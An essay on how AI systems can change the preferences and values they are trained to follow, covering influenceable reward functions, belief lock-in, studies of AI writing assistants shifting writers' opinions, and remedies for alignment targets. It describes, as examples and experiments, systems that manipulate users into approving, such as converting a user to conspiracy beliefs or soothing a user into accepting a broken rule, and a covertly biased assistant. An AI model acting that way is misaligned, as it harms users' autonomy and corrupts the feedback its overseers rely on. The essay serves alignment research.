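Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person should judge a system that changes what the person wants. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, so he scores each later one +100. The total is positive after three rounds, so a system trained to maximise the total of Bob's scores will convert him. No policy is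 best for both versions of Bob, because the original would never want such content and the converted one always would.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, including satisfying the preferences a person starts with, those they hold at each moment or those they end up with. Each objective either allows influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. The paper describes standard RLHF as closest to satisfying the preferences people end up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and the answer may have flattered or misled them. A resemblance target that always uses the latest human sample has the same weakness, because people influenced by earlier models set the standard for the next one.

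### Lock-in

A feedback loop can also make people more confident in something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away, and attributes it to double counting. Suppose a hundred people have a slight hunch. A chatbot learns the hunch from them and repeats it, and each person takes this as independent confirmation. They become surer, the next version of the chatbot learns from their surer statements, and the cycle repeats.

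Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same quantity. The users make their own measurements and also take the chatbot's estimate into account. The chatbot knows only what the users tell it. If λ₁ is how much weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ how much each user gives to the chatbot's, the group never reaches the truth when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

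With 100 users, the threshold is crossed when each side gives the other's beliefs slightly more than a tenth of their stated weight. Below it, the users' own measurements have enough influence that everyone converges on the truth.

Lock-in isn't certain even with millions of users, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the chatbot gets from elsewhere. But it explains why new human data may be worth less than they seem. A developer who treats the data as independent of the last AI model counts some of that model's output as human evidence.

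Qiu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held a view on a contested question from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its own view from the group. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so it's unclear whether real people would converge in the same way.

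For evidence from real users, they examined about 740,000 WildChat conversations. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages, and checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a new version of GPT. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested that variety fell after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

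The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people asked a chatbot about, which isn't the same as what they believe. A person who finds a new version good at one kind of task may use it for that task more often.

### Whether meaning changes as well as style

If models changed only people's wording, many people might not mind whether models had become more like humans or humans more like models. Anderson and colleagues compare the spread of AI-associated words to the concern that models may shape moral beliefs, but their podcast data cover only vocabulary. Studies of AI-assisted writing test more directly whether models also change meaning.

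Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 had it write much of their essay. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them.

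The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. The researchers also used a language model to classify the essays.

Their second study avoids self-selection. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and had three models revise the first drafts using the same feedback. Students mostly made small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that took most essays in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

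One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks. In a "grammar" edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. The study's overall measure of meaning uses numerical representations of each text, which probably also reflect wording. So the study shows that models can change an argument while editing, but not how often they do.

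The third part compares peer reviews for a machine-learning conference, using about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that Pangram classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The study's abstract describes this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3 points. The AI reviews were also less likely to comment on a paper's clarity and more likely to discuss its reproducibility.

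*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* found the opposite shift. About 10,000 readers judged paragraphs on political questions without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when they had AI help. The two results are compatible because the studies gave the model different information. In this study it always received the writer's position, as a rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph, and may have written a more forceful argument for it than the writer would have. In the essay study, people could ask for an essay without saying what they thought. Models therefore don't always push writing towards neutrality, and the direction probably depends on what information they have about the writer's view.

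Other experiments tested whether AI suggestions change writers' opinions as well as their text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

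A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman has since found the same effect for more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The team ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (abstract reprinted in beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). Suggestions during writing changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the change (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

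One reason may be that people write the biased sentences themselves, which can change what they think. *Reactive Writers* describes a related process in which writers who get suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on assessing and developing the suggested ones.

People also adopt an AI's judgments when they aren't writing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Working with the algorithm also increased their bias.

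These experiments show that AI can influence opinions and judgments as well as wording, but not that ordinary chatbots have already changed what the public values. The researchers gave the writing assistants strong opinions and measured attitudes soon after the task. Commercial chatbots may have weaker or less consistent leanings, though people use them far more often.

### Whether the target should follow people

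One view is that language and values have always changed, so an alignment target should change with them. A model that kept to the moral opinions of 1950 would be badly aligned with people today, and so would one that never learned new words. Krueger and colleagues accept part of this view. They want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without preventing people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

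A sample of current behaviour doesn't show why people changed. People who were persuaded by an argument look the same in the data as people who heard a phrase too often. Matching a model to current behaviour is therefore reasonable for things like ordinary vocabulary, where the reason for a change hardly matters, but riskier for moral judgments, where it does.

A change that an AI system causes in people can sometimes count as evidence that the system is aligned. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and a student who has learned algebra from a chatbot is right to agree with it about algebra. Others would say that no such change should count. Taken literally, that rule is too strict, and nobody could reliably remove every AI-caused change from the data.

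A narrower version is hard to reject. A result is evidence that a system is good only if it would be less likely with a bad one. If people drift towards whatever a widely used model does, their agreement with it will grow whether the model is good or bad, so this agreement is weak evidence of the model's quality. The algebra student's agreement is stronger evidence because someone can check the answers.

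A third view is that behaviour was never a sound stand-in for values, even before chatbots. People write insults and spam, and make choices they regret. The writers in the study of political paragraphs usually preferred the AI version of their own opinion. But when asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their views seem more extreme, they gave an average rating of only 35 out of 100. A developer who looked only at their choices would have concluded that they were happy with the result.

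This objection is correct, but developers still need behavioural evidence, because without it they would have only their own opinions to go on. Saying that a distortion is unacceptable is also behaviour, and a chatbot can influence that too. Behaviour can therefore be evidence about values but shouldn't define them, and it becomes worse evidence as models influence it more.

### Testing the remedies

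A frozen reference solves the measurement problem in the two-line model, because comparing the final positions of 1.67, 5 and 10 with people's starting point of 0 shows how far people have moved. A frozen reference works less well as a training target. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that serves only a person's original preferences can trap the person in them. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his wishes, the system would keep showing them to him and steer him back to them if he began to doubt them. Updating the record now and then may not help, because a person kept in one state may ask to stay there.

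Serving the original preferences can even make a person miserable. In another of their examples, Derek wants more than anything to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original preference would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it. So it makes more sense to report a model's distance from a frozen reference than to minimise it.

Developers could instead use people with little exposure to AI as the reference group, since they show roughly how language and opinion would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar objective, based on how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. This objective allows for natural change but excludes any improvement that AI causes in people.

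Such people are also hard to find. By 2025 nearly all of the PRISM-X participants had used a language model, and people who still avoid chatbots may be unusual in other ways. They also read AI-assisted text and talk to people who use chatbots. Suppose that, in the two-line model, a group moves only 2% of the way to the language model each round, while everyone else moves 10% and the language model follows the majority. After ten rounds, the group is at about 0.5 and everyone else is at 1.67. After a hundred rounds, the group has reached about 1.5. A lightly exposed group is therefore useful for a while, but it eventually drifts to the same place as everyone else.

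Another remedy is reflective endorsement, which counts a change as legitimate if people approve of it after thinking it over. An ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, it would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Carroll and colleagues place it among objectives that privilege one set of preferences as the correct one. Someone must still decide which preferences those are, and nobody can observe what people would want with more knowledge and thought.

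Asking people directly is more practical, but the AI's influence may have changed their answers. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries makes her happier than enforcing the rule. She ends up sincerely satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

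In the study of political paragraphs, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce that tendency. Using reward models to choose among possible paragraphs did reduce unwanted distortions, but writers then accepted the AI text less often. Approval is therefore more informative if researchers ask about a specific change, such as seeming more extreme, before showing people the polished result.

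The last remedy is to use standards that don't depend on what people currently do, such as whether a statement is true or a program passes its tests. For a writing assistant, the writer could rate their own position from 0 to 100 before seeing any AI text, and independent readers could then judge what position the finished text expresses. An assistant that moved the text away from the writer's rating would score worse, even if the writer liked the result. This avoids a problem with the target that Abdulhai and colleagues propose, the text a person would have written alone, which is hard to observe and will change if the person absorbs AI wording.

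The main objection to independent standards is that someone has to choose them. No fact determines how many em dashes an essay should have, and a company may have no right to decide for everyone else what counts as a good moral judgment. For preference training, Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into parts and choosing the raters' role for each one. A developer could apply this by checking accuracy against facts and meaning against the writer's stated position, and letting ordinary wording follow current usage. The developer would put moral questions to a representative group of people and record their answers along with how much they use AI.
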